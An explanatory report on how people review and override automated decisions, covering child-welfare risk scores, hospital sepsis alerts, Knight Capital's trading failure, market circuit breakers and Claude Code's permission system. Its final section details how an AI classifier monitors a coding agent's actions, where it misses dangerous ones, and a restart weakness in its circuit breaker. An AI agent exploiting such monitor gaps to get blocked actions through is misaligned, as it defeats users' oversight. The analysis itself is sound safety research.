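Some time after the launch, the county discovered that the tool had been showing some wrong scores. Database queries had returned zeros for some inputs, so the calculation left out parts of a family's record. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with what workers had seen. Most were the same or close, but others were far enough off to change how the rule applied to a call.

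| Calls | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All calls labelled "mandatory screen-in" | 66% |
| Calls with that label only because of a wrong score | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct or too high | about 30% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, too low | almost 60% |

Although each override needed approval, workers overrode the label in 43% of the calls that should not have had it, compared with 34% of all labelled calls. They were better at noticing when the tool had understated a child's risk. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15 but should have been higher, they investigated about twice as often as they did for other calls in that range.

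Investigators' later findings support these choices. Among investigated calls in the same range, the county offered services to more than half of the families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

The workers were much less responsive to scores that were too high. Outside the top range, they investigated these calls about as often as calls with a correct score. They also investigated more than half of the calls mistakenly labeled "mandatory". Some of those visits may have been right anyway, because what the caller said could have justified a visit even though the tool calculated the risk incorrectly.

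The workers could not have found these errors by examining the tool's reasons, because it gave none. De-Arteaga and colleagues believe it helped that workers still had the caller's account and the county's records, which contained the correct history. All of them had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. They may have judged the calls on better information without noticing anything wrong with the scores. New workers who have never screened calls without a score might not do as well.

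The researchers see two ways workers might have responded if the tool had displayed the inputs behind each score. They might have noticed that a family with a long history was listed as having none, and reported the fault. Or they might have trusted the summary, stopped opening the full record, and missed more children at risk. The tutoring experiment makes the second outcome plausible. The displayed inputs would have been easy to check against the records, but only for workers who still read the records.

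### Reasons that fit every case

A worker has to defend an override to the supervisor who must approve it. Many organisations would also ask for written reasons, but a reviewer's reasons can be as uninformative as an AI's.

Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed word-for-word transcripts of discussions among caseworkers. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When a score differed from their own view, they said this was because the algorithm lacked context and relied too much on the past or on particular risk factors. They rarely changed a decision to match the score, although they did not object to such tools on principle.

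These criticisms may well be true, but they apply to every score the tool produces. A caseworker who writes "the score relies too much on old history" gives a supervisor nothing to check, and could write the same sentence about a child who is in danger. A reason specific to the family, such as "The three earlier reports concern the father, who moved away in 2019; see the custody order," can be verified in a minute. The fields that make an AI's rationale checkable would also make a caseworker's reasons checkable.

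Specific reasons also help the people who maintain the system. If workers had noted why they investigated families with low scores, entries such as "record shows earlier placements, score is 4" might have exposed the fault in Allegheny sooner. Missing history would usually make a score too low, so the most informative overrides were decisions to screen in calls that the tool had rated as low-risk. But workers did not have to explain those decisions, because the approval rule covered only decisions to screen out calls with high scores.

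### Who has to justify what

If overriding the AI requires a written reason and accepting its output takes one click, acceptance is easier. A simple model shows how much this could matter. Let P be the reviewer's estimate of the probability that the AI is wrong, v the value she places on a right decision, and k the effort of justifying each choice. With two possible outcomes, she should override when:

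P × v − k(override) > (1 − P) × v − k(accept)

Rearranged, this becomes:

P > ½ + [k(override) − k(accept)] / 2v

If overriding and accepting take the same effort, a reviewer overrides whenever she thinks the AI is more likely wrong than right. Suppose that justifying an override takes extra effort equivalent to 40% of v, the value she places on a correct decision. She then overrides only when she thinks the AI is more than 70% likely to be wrong, so she accepts some outputs that she believes are probably wrong. The effect shrinks as v grows, so paperwork should distort a decision about a child's safety less than a decision about a parking fine. It is strongest for a tired reviewer who has stopped caring about individual cases.

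Favouring acceptance can improve accuracy, however. The tutors who saw only the AI's verdict overrode it in about 23 of every 100 judgements, and about 7 of those 23 overrides were right. They would have been more accurate if they had never overridden it, so a rule that discouraged overrides would have helped. But the alert reviewer in the invented loan example is better at finding errors. If extra paperwork raised her criterion c by 0.5 and left her sensitivity unchanged, she would fix about 82 errors instead of 112 and spoil about 8 right decisions instead of 29, a slightly worse result overall. An organisation therefore needs to know how often its reviewers' overrides are right before it can tell whether to encourage or discourage them.

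One kind of error may also do more harm than the other. Allegheny's original rule made it harder to leave a high-risk child without a visit but created no similar obstacle to investigating. That is a reasonable choice if a missed case of abuse is much worse than an unnecessary visit, although unnecessary investigations harm families too.

The strongest argument for requiring reasons for overrides is accountability. If a child comes to harm after a worker screened out a call with a score of 20, the county must be able to find out why. But the same argument applies to acceptances. A family that the county investigated because of a miscalculated score deserves a better explanation than "the tool recommended it". An organisation that records reasons only for overrides also has no evidence that its reviewers properly considered the outputs they accepted, and the EDPS would count outputs accepted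 without such consideration as automated decisions.

Requiring reasons for both would remove the difference in effort. It might also reduce automation bias, since De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people relied less blindly on automation when they were accountable for their decisions.

The drawback of requiring reasons for every flagged decision is the amount of writing. In the loan example, the alert reviewer overrides about 141 of the 1,140 flagged decisions. At two minutes each, writing reasons for the overrides takes under 5 hours, while writing them for all the flagged decisions takes 38. A reviewer with a long queue would soon be pasting "agree with the assessment" into the box, which makes a decision look considered when it wasn't.

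A shorter requirement avoids much of this. Whether she accepts or overrides, the reviewer could name the one fact in the file that most supports her decision and say where it is. This takes a few seconds once she has read the file, but is hard to do without reading it. If even this is too much, the system could ask for it on every override and on a random share of acceptances, chosen after she has decided, so that she would have to expect the question either way. Overrides would still take somewhat more effort on average.

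## Sepsis warnings in hospitals: interrupting alerts and passive displays

Doctors on a hospital ward have no worklist for sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Unlike a radiologist, who reads a mammogram because it is next on her list, a ward doctor may have no reason to open a patient's record until a warning appears.

Early treatment of sepsis saves lives, so many US hospitals run software that scores each patient's risk and alerts staff when it is high. Like PRAIM's safety net, the alert prompts a doctor to reconsider her judgement. If she decides the patient does not have sepsis and dismisses the alert, she overrides the AI.

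### From a patient's record to an alert

Hundreds of hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, from Epic Systems, which also sells electronic patient records. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) describes how the current version works. Every 15 minutes, it uses 66 items of information to calculate a score from 0 to 100 for each patient. Like Transpara's score for mammograms, the score ranks patients by risk and is not a probability. Each hospital picks a threshold, and the software issues an alert when a patient's score reaches it.

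The first version of Epic's sepsis prediction tool, released in 2018, could raise an alert because a doctor had already ordered antibiotics, which were among its inputs. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so such an alert gave them little new evidence. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had also defined the start of sepsis as the moment when a clinician intervened.

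*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) cites an evaluation in which a sepsis model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases overall, but in only 53% when the researchers used data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

### The 2021 test at Michigan

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the first version at the University of Michigan's health system. They studied 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019, and counted a score of 6 or higher as an alert.

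| Hospital stays | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, although it flagged 18% of all stays. Patients with sepsis were only about twice as likely to set off an alert as patients without it (33% against 17%). Only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight of them to find one case, even if they looked only at the first alert for each patient.

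Doctors were already treating most of the patients identified by the 843 correct alerts. Only 183 of these alerts were for patients who had not received antibiotics in time. To find each of these patients, staff would have had to assess 38 people.

Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, while the Michigan researchers measured 0.63. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis differently, using billing codes. The study measured how many alerts the model would produce, not how staff responded.

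### How clinicians answered TREWS

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University did measure responses, using a different model, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* summarises the results for 469,419 emergency visits and hospital stays at five hospitals.

TREWS raised alerts for 31,591 of them. Clinicians could open an alert, see the model's analysis and record whether they believed the patient had sepsis. They recorded an answer for 89% of the alerts, 53% within an hour and 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

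The researchers later used the patients' records to work out who had sepsis, which makes it possible to follow those cases through the system.

| Visits and stays with sepsis | Number |
|---|---|
| Total | 9,805 |
| With a TREWS alert | 8,033 |
| With an alert and a clinician's evaluation | about 7,600 |
| With an alert and a clinician's confirmation | 5,388 |

Clinicians dismissed about 2,200 of the correct alerts and left about 400 unanswered. Some of the dismissals may have been right at the time, because clinicians were asked whether the patient had sepsis then, and some patients developed it later.

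Clinicians were reasonably good at telling correct alerts from false ones. They confirmed 71% of the alerts for patients with sepsis and about 25% of those for patients without it. That gives a d′ of about 1.2, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 for the car buyers and tutors in earlier sections. The clinicians had an advantage because they could examine the patient as well as read the AI's output.

### Faster antibiotics and lower mortality

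Among patients with sepsis, the median time from TREWS alert to antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when clinicians dismissed or did not evaluate it, after adjustment for other differences. Mirugwe also credits TREWS with lower mortality from sepsis, citing what he calls a prospective trial. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 systematic review, more accurately describes the TREWS research as a cohort study, in which researchers follow patients without randomly assigning them to groups.

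It's unclear from this evidence how much of the benefit came from TREWS. A clinician who confirms an alert believes the patient has sepsis, so she will probably order antibiotics soon, and might have done so without the alert. Clinicians were also more likely to dismiss correct alerts for patients who lacked typical symptoms or were severely ill, and severely ill patients are more likely to die however their doctor responds to an alert. As in PRAIM, statistical adjustment can't fully make up for the lack of random assignment, because the record doesn't contain everything a doctor notices at the bedside.

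The review also describes a randomised trial, which largely avoids this problem. In a hospital in Thailand, 68% of sepsis patients in the group with AI alerts received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under usual care. Within three hours, the gap was about 5.5 percentage points. This is good evidence that alerts can speed up treatment, at least in one hospital, but faster treatment is a more modest result than fewer deaths.

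### The second Epic model

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first version. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. For each system, they set the threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

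| Range across four health systems | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Flag precision | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The second version was better everywhere, with about twice the precision, but at least 74% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. The threshold that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across hospitals, so hospitals, like breast screening programmes, can't simply copy one another's thresholds.

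The 60% figure also excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour and before a blood count was available, because the model needs that result to give a reliable score that early. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. If they count as misses, the model caught about 42% of cases there.

The precision figures count each patient once, but a doctor may get several alerts about the same patient. When Wong and colleagues counted every score above the threshold in their 2026 study, sepsis followed within 12 hours for one in every 21 to 35 alerts.

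Tuttle and colleagues examined this difference in a preprint on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals, where the second version ran without showing its scores to staff. Its precision was 14.5% when counted by patient, or about 6 false alerts for each correct one. Precision was 4%, or 24 false alerts for each correct one, when each prediction was counted separately and sepsis had to follow within eight hours. The AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62.

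Counting by patient makes the model look better partly because patients without sepsis usually went home within hours, which left little time for a false alarm. Counting by prediction is closer to what a doctor would experience. However, unlike the four health systems in the other study, these hospitals had not adjusted the model to their own patients, so it may have performed worse than it could have.

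### Pop-ups, messages and displays

One way for a hospital to deliver the alert is a pop-up that covers the doctor's screen until she responds. It is hard to miss, but it interrupts her work, and at a precision of 12%, about seven out of eight interruptions concern a patient without sepsis.

A message to a named person makes someone responsible for responding, and it can go to more than one person. Wong and colleagues cite a randomised hospital initiative that aimed to get antibiotics to patients sooner by sending sepsis warnings to both the treating clinician and a pharmacist.

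A passive display, such as a score or an icon in the patient list, does not interrupt staff. They have to notice it and choose to open it, so a hospital might expect them to ignore it.

The TREWS results suggest that clinicians don't have to be interrupted to evaluate alerts. They could choose whether to open each alert, and they still evaluated 89% of them. But the display alone may not explain this. TREWS had a precision of about 25%, twice that of the first Epic model at Michigan. Before the launch, educators had also explained the system to staff and found clinicians at each hospital to support it.

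Mirugwe reports a much lower response to the Epic model, with staff at one large health system acknowledging only 13% of its alerts in 2023. The figure is second-hand, and he doesn't say whether the alerts were pop-ups, so it is poor evidence for or against any method of delivery. A fair comparison would randomly assign wards to receive the same model's alerts either as pop-ups or on a passive display.

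Clinicians' stated preferences are weaker evidence than their behaviour. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) showed 11 clinicians pairs of mock alerts about a choice of intravenous fluid. Ten preferred an opt-in design to an opt-out one, but the two versions also differed in wording, so the default may not fully explain the preference. In the researchers' survey of 57 clinicians, 75% said they would trust AI for a stable patient but only 44% for a critically ill one. Clinicians may therefore trust sepsis alerts less when the patient is critically ill.

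### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue occurs when people respond less to warnings because most of them prove unnecessary. Low precision contributes because a doctor who found nothing behind the last ten alerts expects little from the next one. Workload also contributes, even if she still trusts the alerts. If each alert takes five minutes to check, checking 8 alerts per sepsis case takes 40 minutes, and checking 35 takes almost three hours.

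The TREWS data are consistent with a workload effect. Clinicians were less likely to evaluate an alert within three hours after many alerts in the previous 24 hours. A high number of admissions had no clear effect, which suggests that the alerts were more of a burden than a busy hospital. Clinicians were also more likely to dismiss correct alerts in the evening and at night. But those who had recently evaluated an alert were more likely to evaluate the next one, so repeated contact with a reasonably precise system does not necessarily wear clinicians out.

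The simplest way to reduce the number of alerts is to mute them for a while after the first one. In Wong and colleagues' 2026 study, a simulated eight-hour mute greatly reduced their number, but precision stayed low. Tuttle and colleagues found that the same rule reduced the AUC from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance.

Muting did so badly in the data because of when the alerts came. Scores were most likely to reach the threshold in the first two hours after arrival, and 72% of sepsis cases began within the first 12 hours. An early false alert therefore silenced the system when sepsis was most likely. For example, a false alert at 8 a.m. would block a correct one at 2 p.m. The simulation may overstate the harm, since a doctor who checked the patient at 8 a.m. might still be monitoring them at 2 p.m.

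After feedback from clinicians, the TREWS team instead delayed the first alert until the patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction. This gives up some warning time, but a doctor who responds is more likely to find something wrong. The 89% response rate comes from the version with the delay, so it doesn't show how much the delay helped.

A hospital can also add a step before the alert reaches a doctor. Wong and colleagues suggest a check by a bedside nurse or a short team meeting. Suppose 20 of 100 flagged patients have sepsis, and a nurse forwards the alerts for 90% of the patients with sepsis and 30% of the others. The doctor then gets 42 alerts, 18 of them correct, and precision rises from 20% to 43%. The check takes some of the nurse's time and misses two patients with sepsis. Unlike muting, it improves precision, because the nurse adds information the model didn't have.

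Hospitals can also match the response to the alert's precision. Over a whole hospital stay, the second Epic model produced only 4 to 8 alerts for every one that was followed by sepsis. Wong and colleagues consider that good enough for a response that takes little effort, such as adding the patient to a watchlist without interrupting anyone.

### What an override rate can hide

As with the police officers who nearly always followed VioGén, a low override rate could reflect good advice or unthinking acceptance. A hospital might still use the rate to judge an alert system because it is easy to calculate. In every row of this invented example, reviewers override 10% of 1,000 outputs.

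| Invented example: 1,000 outputs, 100 overrides | Wrong outputs | Overrides of wrong outputs | Overrides of right outputs | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good AI, careful reviewers | 100 | 90 | 10 | 20 |
| Poor AI, trusting reviewers | 400 | 70 | 30 | 360 |
| Good AI, random overrides | 100 | 10 | 90 | 180 |

A high rejection rate is just as ambiguous. Clinicians rejected 62% of the TREWS alerts they evaluated, but about 73% of those alerts were for patients without sepsis, so clinicians who judged every alert correctly would have rejected even more. A manager who pressed them to accept more alerts could have caused unnecessary treatment.

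*Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues, 2025) reports that a framework based on confidence and transparency cut the override rate from 87.64% to 33.29%. No clinician accepted or rejected a diagnosis in the study, although the paper presents the drop as a sign of greater acceptance by clinicians.

The researchers used 6,689 records of heart and vascular disease from a Boston hospital, dating from 2001 to 2012. A language model, Qwen 2.5, wrote a diagnosis for each case, stated its confidence and rated how transparent its explanation was. A formula then gave each diagnosis a score:

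score = a × confidence + b × similarity + c × length

Similarity is how closely the diagnosis matched the one doctors had recorded, and length is scored higher for diagnoses of 30 to 100 characters. The researchers counted an override if the score was below a threshold. The weights a, b and c and the threshold depended on the model's rating of its own transparency.

Suppose a diagnosis gets 0.9 for confidence, 0.2 for similarity and 1 for length. If the model rates its transparency as high, the score is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.71, which is above the threshold of 0.55, so the formula accepts the diagnosis. If the model rates its transparency as low, the weights change and the threshold rises to 0.70. The score is then 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.56, so the formula overrides the same diagnosis.

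The drop from 87.64% to 33.29% came after the researchers repeatedly adjusted the thresholds and other settings. They report override rates of 99.3% for diagnoses with 70–79% confidence and 1.7% for those with 90–99%. This pattern is largely a result of the formula, which gives confidence the most weight unless transparency is low.

Yu and colleagues did not report how many of the accepted diagnoses were correct. They say they penalised wrong acceptances more heavily than overrides when tuning the formula. Similarity to the doctors' diagnosis is a partial check, but the formula can accept a diagnosis with a similarity of only 0.2, as in the example. A live system also couldn't use this check until the doctors had made their own diagnosis.

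The researchers plan to compare the formula's overrides with those of real physicians. Until then, the lower rate shows only that the formula became more lenient. Setting every threshold to zero would have cut the override rate to 0% without changing any of the 6,689 diagnoses.

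## Stock markets and coding agents: automatic stops that wait for a human

When nobody answers a sepsis alert, the patient's treatment continues as before. An unanswered warning does more damage when the system keeps acting, because the system can repeat one mistake thousands of times before anyone looks. A circuit breaker halts the system before people work out what went wrong.

On 1 August 2012, about 45 minutes of faulty trading cost the US stockbroker Knight Capital more than $460 million. Its order router, which had no circuit breaker, was fixed-rule software, not AI. But the failure is unusually well documented, and the same thing could happen with any system that acts faster than people can check it.

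### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under a rule that makes brokers control the risks of their access to the market.

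Knight's router, called SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller orders and sent them to stock exchanges. An old function in the router, Power Peg, had once done this too. It counted the shares already traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step to another part of the router, and it never tested whether Power Peg still worked.

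In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician installed it on seven of the router's servers but missed the eighth. No second person checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring one to do so.

When the first orders for the new programme arrived, seven servers handled them correctly. On the eighth, the setting started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it could no longer detect when a customer's order was complete. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the orders were complete but did not pass this information to the router. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold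 $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

### Warnings that nobody treated as alerts

At 8:01 a.m. an internal system began sending automated emails to a group of Knight's staff that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". It had sent 97 of them by the time the market opened at 9:30. Nobody acted on them before the open or used them to find the fault afterwards.

Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The emails identified the right system and the right piece of code, and all of them resulted from the installation mistake. But Knight had no procedure for reviewing them, so this was not a case of alert fatigue. The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the losses by including the emails in its routine monitoring.

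The second warning appeared when the market opened. Senior staff saw large positions building up in an account that held, among other things, trades the system could not match to a customer's order. The account had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it did not stop any trading. Knight's monitoring tool sent no alerts and did not display the limits, so the person watching had to know them. It also lagged when trading was heavy. Because the account combined positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

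No one could have enforced that $2 million limit by hand. Knight's unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of $2.5 million a second, and at that pace they would have passed the limit in under a second. A much looser automatic limit could still have prevented most of the damage. At the same average pace, a $100 million limit would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds, and Knight would have lost about $7 million if losses grew in proportion to positions.

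Knight had automatic stops for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but none for the router as a whole. Staff also had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so they tried to repair this one while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made the problem worse because those servers started running Power Peg too.

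### The parts of a circuit breaker

Designing a circuit breaker involves five choices, which the US stock market's rules and an invented breaker for Knight's router illustrate.

| Part | US market-wide breaker | Invented breaker for Knight's router |
|---|---|---|
| Measured quantity | Fall in the S&P 500 share index since the previous day's close | Value of positions that match no customer order |
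| Limit | 7%, 13% and 20% | $100 million |
| Scope of the halt | Trading across US stock markets | New orders from this router |
| Who may restart it | Nobody has to: trading resumes on a schedule | A risk manager outside the team that runs the router |
| Evidence needed | None | The cause is known and a test order stops when complete |

The market-wide breaker is for falls so severe that they may exhaust liquidity, leaving too few buyers for people to sell at a reasonable price, according to NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024). A fall of 7% or 13% halts trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the rest of the day. According to an SEC notice, the 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day, and only before 3:25 p.m. (the market usually closes at 4 p.m.).

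A breaker has to measure something that reveals the kind of failure it is meant to stop. Knight's router had one automatic check, which kept the price of an order within 9.5% of the current market price. But the check did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as the 212 had, and most of the faulty orders would have looked normal individually. Only their total was clearly abnormal. Comparing the orders entering the router with those leaving it would have shown 212 going in and millions coming out.

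A limit can also become outdated without anyone changing it, as the recall threshold did in London's breast screening. The first US rules, from 1988, halted trading for an hour if the Dow Jones index fell by 250 points, according to the SEC. A 250-point fall is 12.5% of an index at 2,000 but about 4% of one at 6,000, so a smaller percentage fall triggers the halt as share prices rise. Regulators raised the limit to 350 points in 1997. The current rules use percentages, and *Stock market circuit breakers* explains that the markets recalculate the trigger levels every day from the previous close.

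The right condition for restarting depends on why the breaker tripped. A timer is reasonable for a stock market, where the halt gives investors time to read the news and find out who is willing to buy. A timer would not have helped with Knight's router, which would have resumed the same faulty trading 15 minutes later.

### China's 5% limit

A circuit breaker may speed up the behaviour it is supposed to stop. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide breaker that paused trading after a 5% move in the main share index and closed the market for the day after a 7% move. It tripped on two of its first four days, MIT Sloan reports, and the authorities quickly abolished it.

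The prospect of a trading halt can make investors sell sooner, which brings the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect. For example, an investor needs to sell some shares this week. The index is down 4%, and she knows that a fall of one more percentage point would stop her from selling. So she sells now, which pushes prices down slightly and gives other investors even more reason to sell.

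*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of a market with a circuit breaker. In the model, trading increases and price swings become much larger as prices approach the limit, which makes a halt more likely. An earlier version (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) also found that the breaker tends to lower share prices.

A simpler calculation shows why larger swings matter most when the limit is near. Suppose the index moves randomly with no upward or downward trend. Let d be the distance to the limit and σ the standard deviation of the index's movement over the next hour, both in percentage points. Φ is the share of a normal curve that lies below a given value. Then:

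chance of reaching the limit within the hour = 2 × Φ(−d/σ)

If the index is down 4% and the limit is 5%, d is 1. If σ is 0.5, the chance of a halt is about 5%. If fear of the halt doubles σ to 1, the chance rises to 32%. With a 7% limit, as in the United States, d is 3, and the chance is below 0.3% even if σ is 1.

The evidence from China is mixed. Kim, Suardi and Zhao studied the two days with halts, 4 and 7 January, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*. They found that the halts failed to calm the market and made prices slower to adjust to new information. They also describe a magnet effect near the limits. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) looked at a small group of shares that hit their daily price ceilings during the crash. By one measure, the pull of those ceilings grew six-fold when the index came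 within 3% of the market-wide limit.

By contrast, *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?* used intraday data and found no magnet effect between the first limit and the second. The study does not rule out an effect before the first halt, but a strong effect should have been easy to see once trading resumed, when the second limit was only two percentage points away.

All of these studies rely on limited data. *Magnet effects of circuit breakers in electronic order-driven markets* (Xiang and Lu, 2023) uses more than 30 million observations, but they come from only four halts. Prices were already falling when the breaker tripped, and we can't observe whether they would have fallen more slowly without it. The magnet effect is plausible, but its size is uncertain. Chen and colleagues find that a breaker can leave investors better or worse off overall.

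Moving the limit further away reduces the problem but allows more damage before the halt. It also leaves open whether a halt is useful. JD Supra notes that the US circuit breaker tripped on 9 March 2020, early in the pandemic. Chen has asked whether the US market needed to pause so often during a shock with a real cause, since the bad news is still there when trading resumes.

The magnet effect also requires people who know about the limit and stand to lose something from a halt, so a tight limit on Knight's router would not have made it trade faster. A bank's circuit breaker on automatic loan refusals could cause a mild version of the effect if staff who expected a halt rushed their own cases through first.

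### Asking permission before each action

A coding agent is a language model that writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. It can make mistakes that are hard to undo, such as deleting files or publishing private data. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally stopped for approval before every command and file change. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) acknowledges that users therefore couldn't start a long task and leave.

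Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. As with the police officers who used VioGén, a high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. They may read plans more carefully, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with, including matters of taste.

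An experiment provides better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a second AI model decides whether to allow an action.

| 1,053 dangerous commands | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
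|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. Requiring approval from both would have caught only six more commands than auto mode alone. The testers also got worse over time, blocking about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as one would expect if approving had become a habit.

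Anthropic ran this research on its own product, and the testers worked in an environment where mistakes could not harm their own projects. A developer whose files are at risk might read more carefully. The experiment also doesn't show how many harmless commands each side would have blocked. Even so, a difference this large is unlikely to disappear with more motivated testers, and the decline within sessions is a serious problem for any system that asks for approval hundreds of times.

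Experienced users rely less on approving individual actions and interrupt more often. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages) in which the user interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%.

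Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving to supervising. The Decoder is less impressed, emphasising that experienced users do not intervene much more often. The data do not show whether users interrupted at the right time, so they can't establish whether the supervision is effective. In about a third of interruptions, users gave Claude missing information or a correction, but in 17% they interrupted because it was slow or doing too much.

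### What runs without asking

Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and Team plans in August 2026. According to its current documentation, *Permission modes*, auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions on every plan, with some exceptions. Reading files and editing them inside the project folder usually need no review. Most other actions, including many commands, go to the second model, called the classifier.

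| Allowed by default | Blocked by default |
|---|---|
| Editing files in the project folder | Irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session |
| Installing software the project already lists | Downloading code and running it |
| Requests that only read from the web | Sending sensitive data to outside services |
| Deleting jobs that Claude created in the same session | Mass deletion in cloud storage |
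| Uploading changes to the project's own repository | Releasing software to live systems |

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. That is sensible, since written reasons swayed the tutors who judged praise.

The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick decision and leans towards blocking. If it decides to block, the second reasons through the case and can reverse that decision.

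| Error rates in Anthropic's tests | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real actions) |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Adding the second stage eliminated most unnecessary blocks but more than doubled the share of dangerous actions that went ahead. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. The test included only 52 dangerous actions, of which about nine (17%) were missed, so the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

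Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### When repeated blocks bring the user back

After an action is blocked, the session continues. The agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to proceed. Halting the session at every block would be wasteful, because many blocks are probably false alarms. If 10 of every 10,000 actions were dangerous, the error rates above would give about 8 correct blocks and 40 false ones, a flag precision of 17%.

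Claude Code's auto mode has a circuit breaker like the stock market's, triggered by repeated blocks. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user for approval again. Users can't change these limits. The pause stops only automatic approval, so the agent can keep working if the user approves its actions.

False alarms often share a cause, so several can occur in a row. If they were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.4%, three harmless actions in a row would all be blocked only about once in 16 million tries. According to Anthropic, repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems, so it makes the same mistake about every similar action. The user is then the right person to ask, because she knows, for example, whether a server is hers.

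At the same error rate, false alarms alone would bring a session to the total of 20 after about 5,000 harmless actions, so reaching that total in a very long session may be only weak evidence that something is wrong.

The restart is the weak point, because approving the prompted action switches auto mode back on, and users approved 97% of ordinary prompts. They may take more care with a rare prompt that follows several blocks, but Anthropic's approval figures do not separate such prompts from the others. A stricter circuit breaker could ask the user to explain why the blocked action is safe before automatic approval resumes.

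### When nobody answers

Many people use coding agents so that they can do something else while the agent works. Anthropic reports that the longest 0.1% of Claude Code's turns lasted more than 45 minutes in early 2026. There may therefore be nobody at the screen when a prompt appears, and the system needs a default, either to proceed with the action or to hold it.

Let p be the probability that the action is wrong, L the loss if a wrong action goes ahead, and D the cost of holding a right one. Proceeding costs p × L on average, and holding costs (1 − p) × D. Holding is better when:

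p > D / (L + D)

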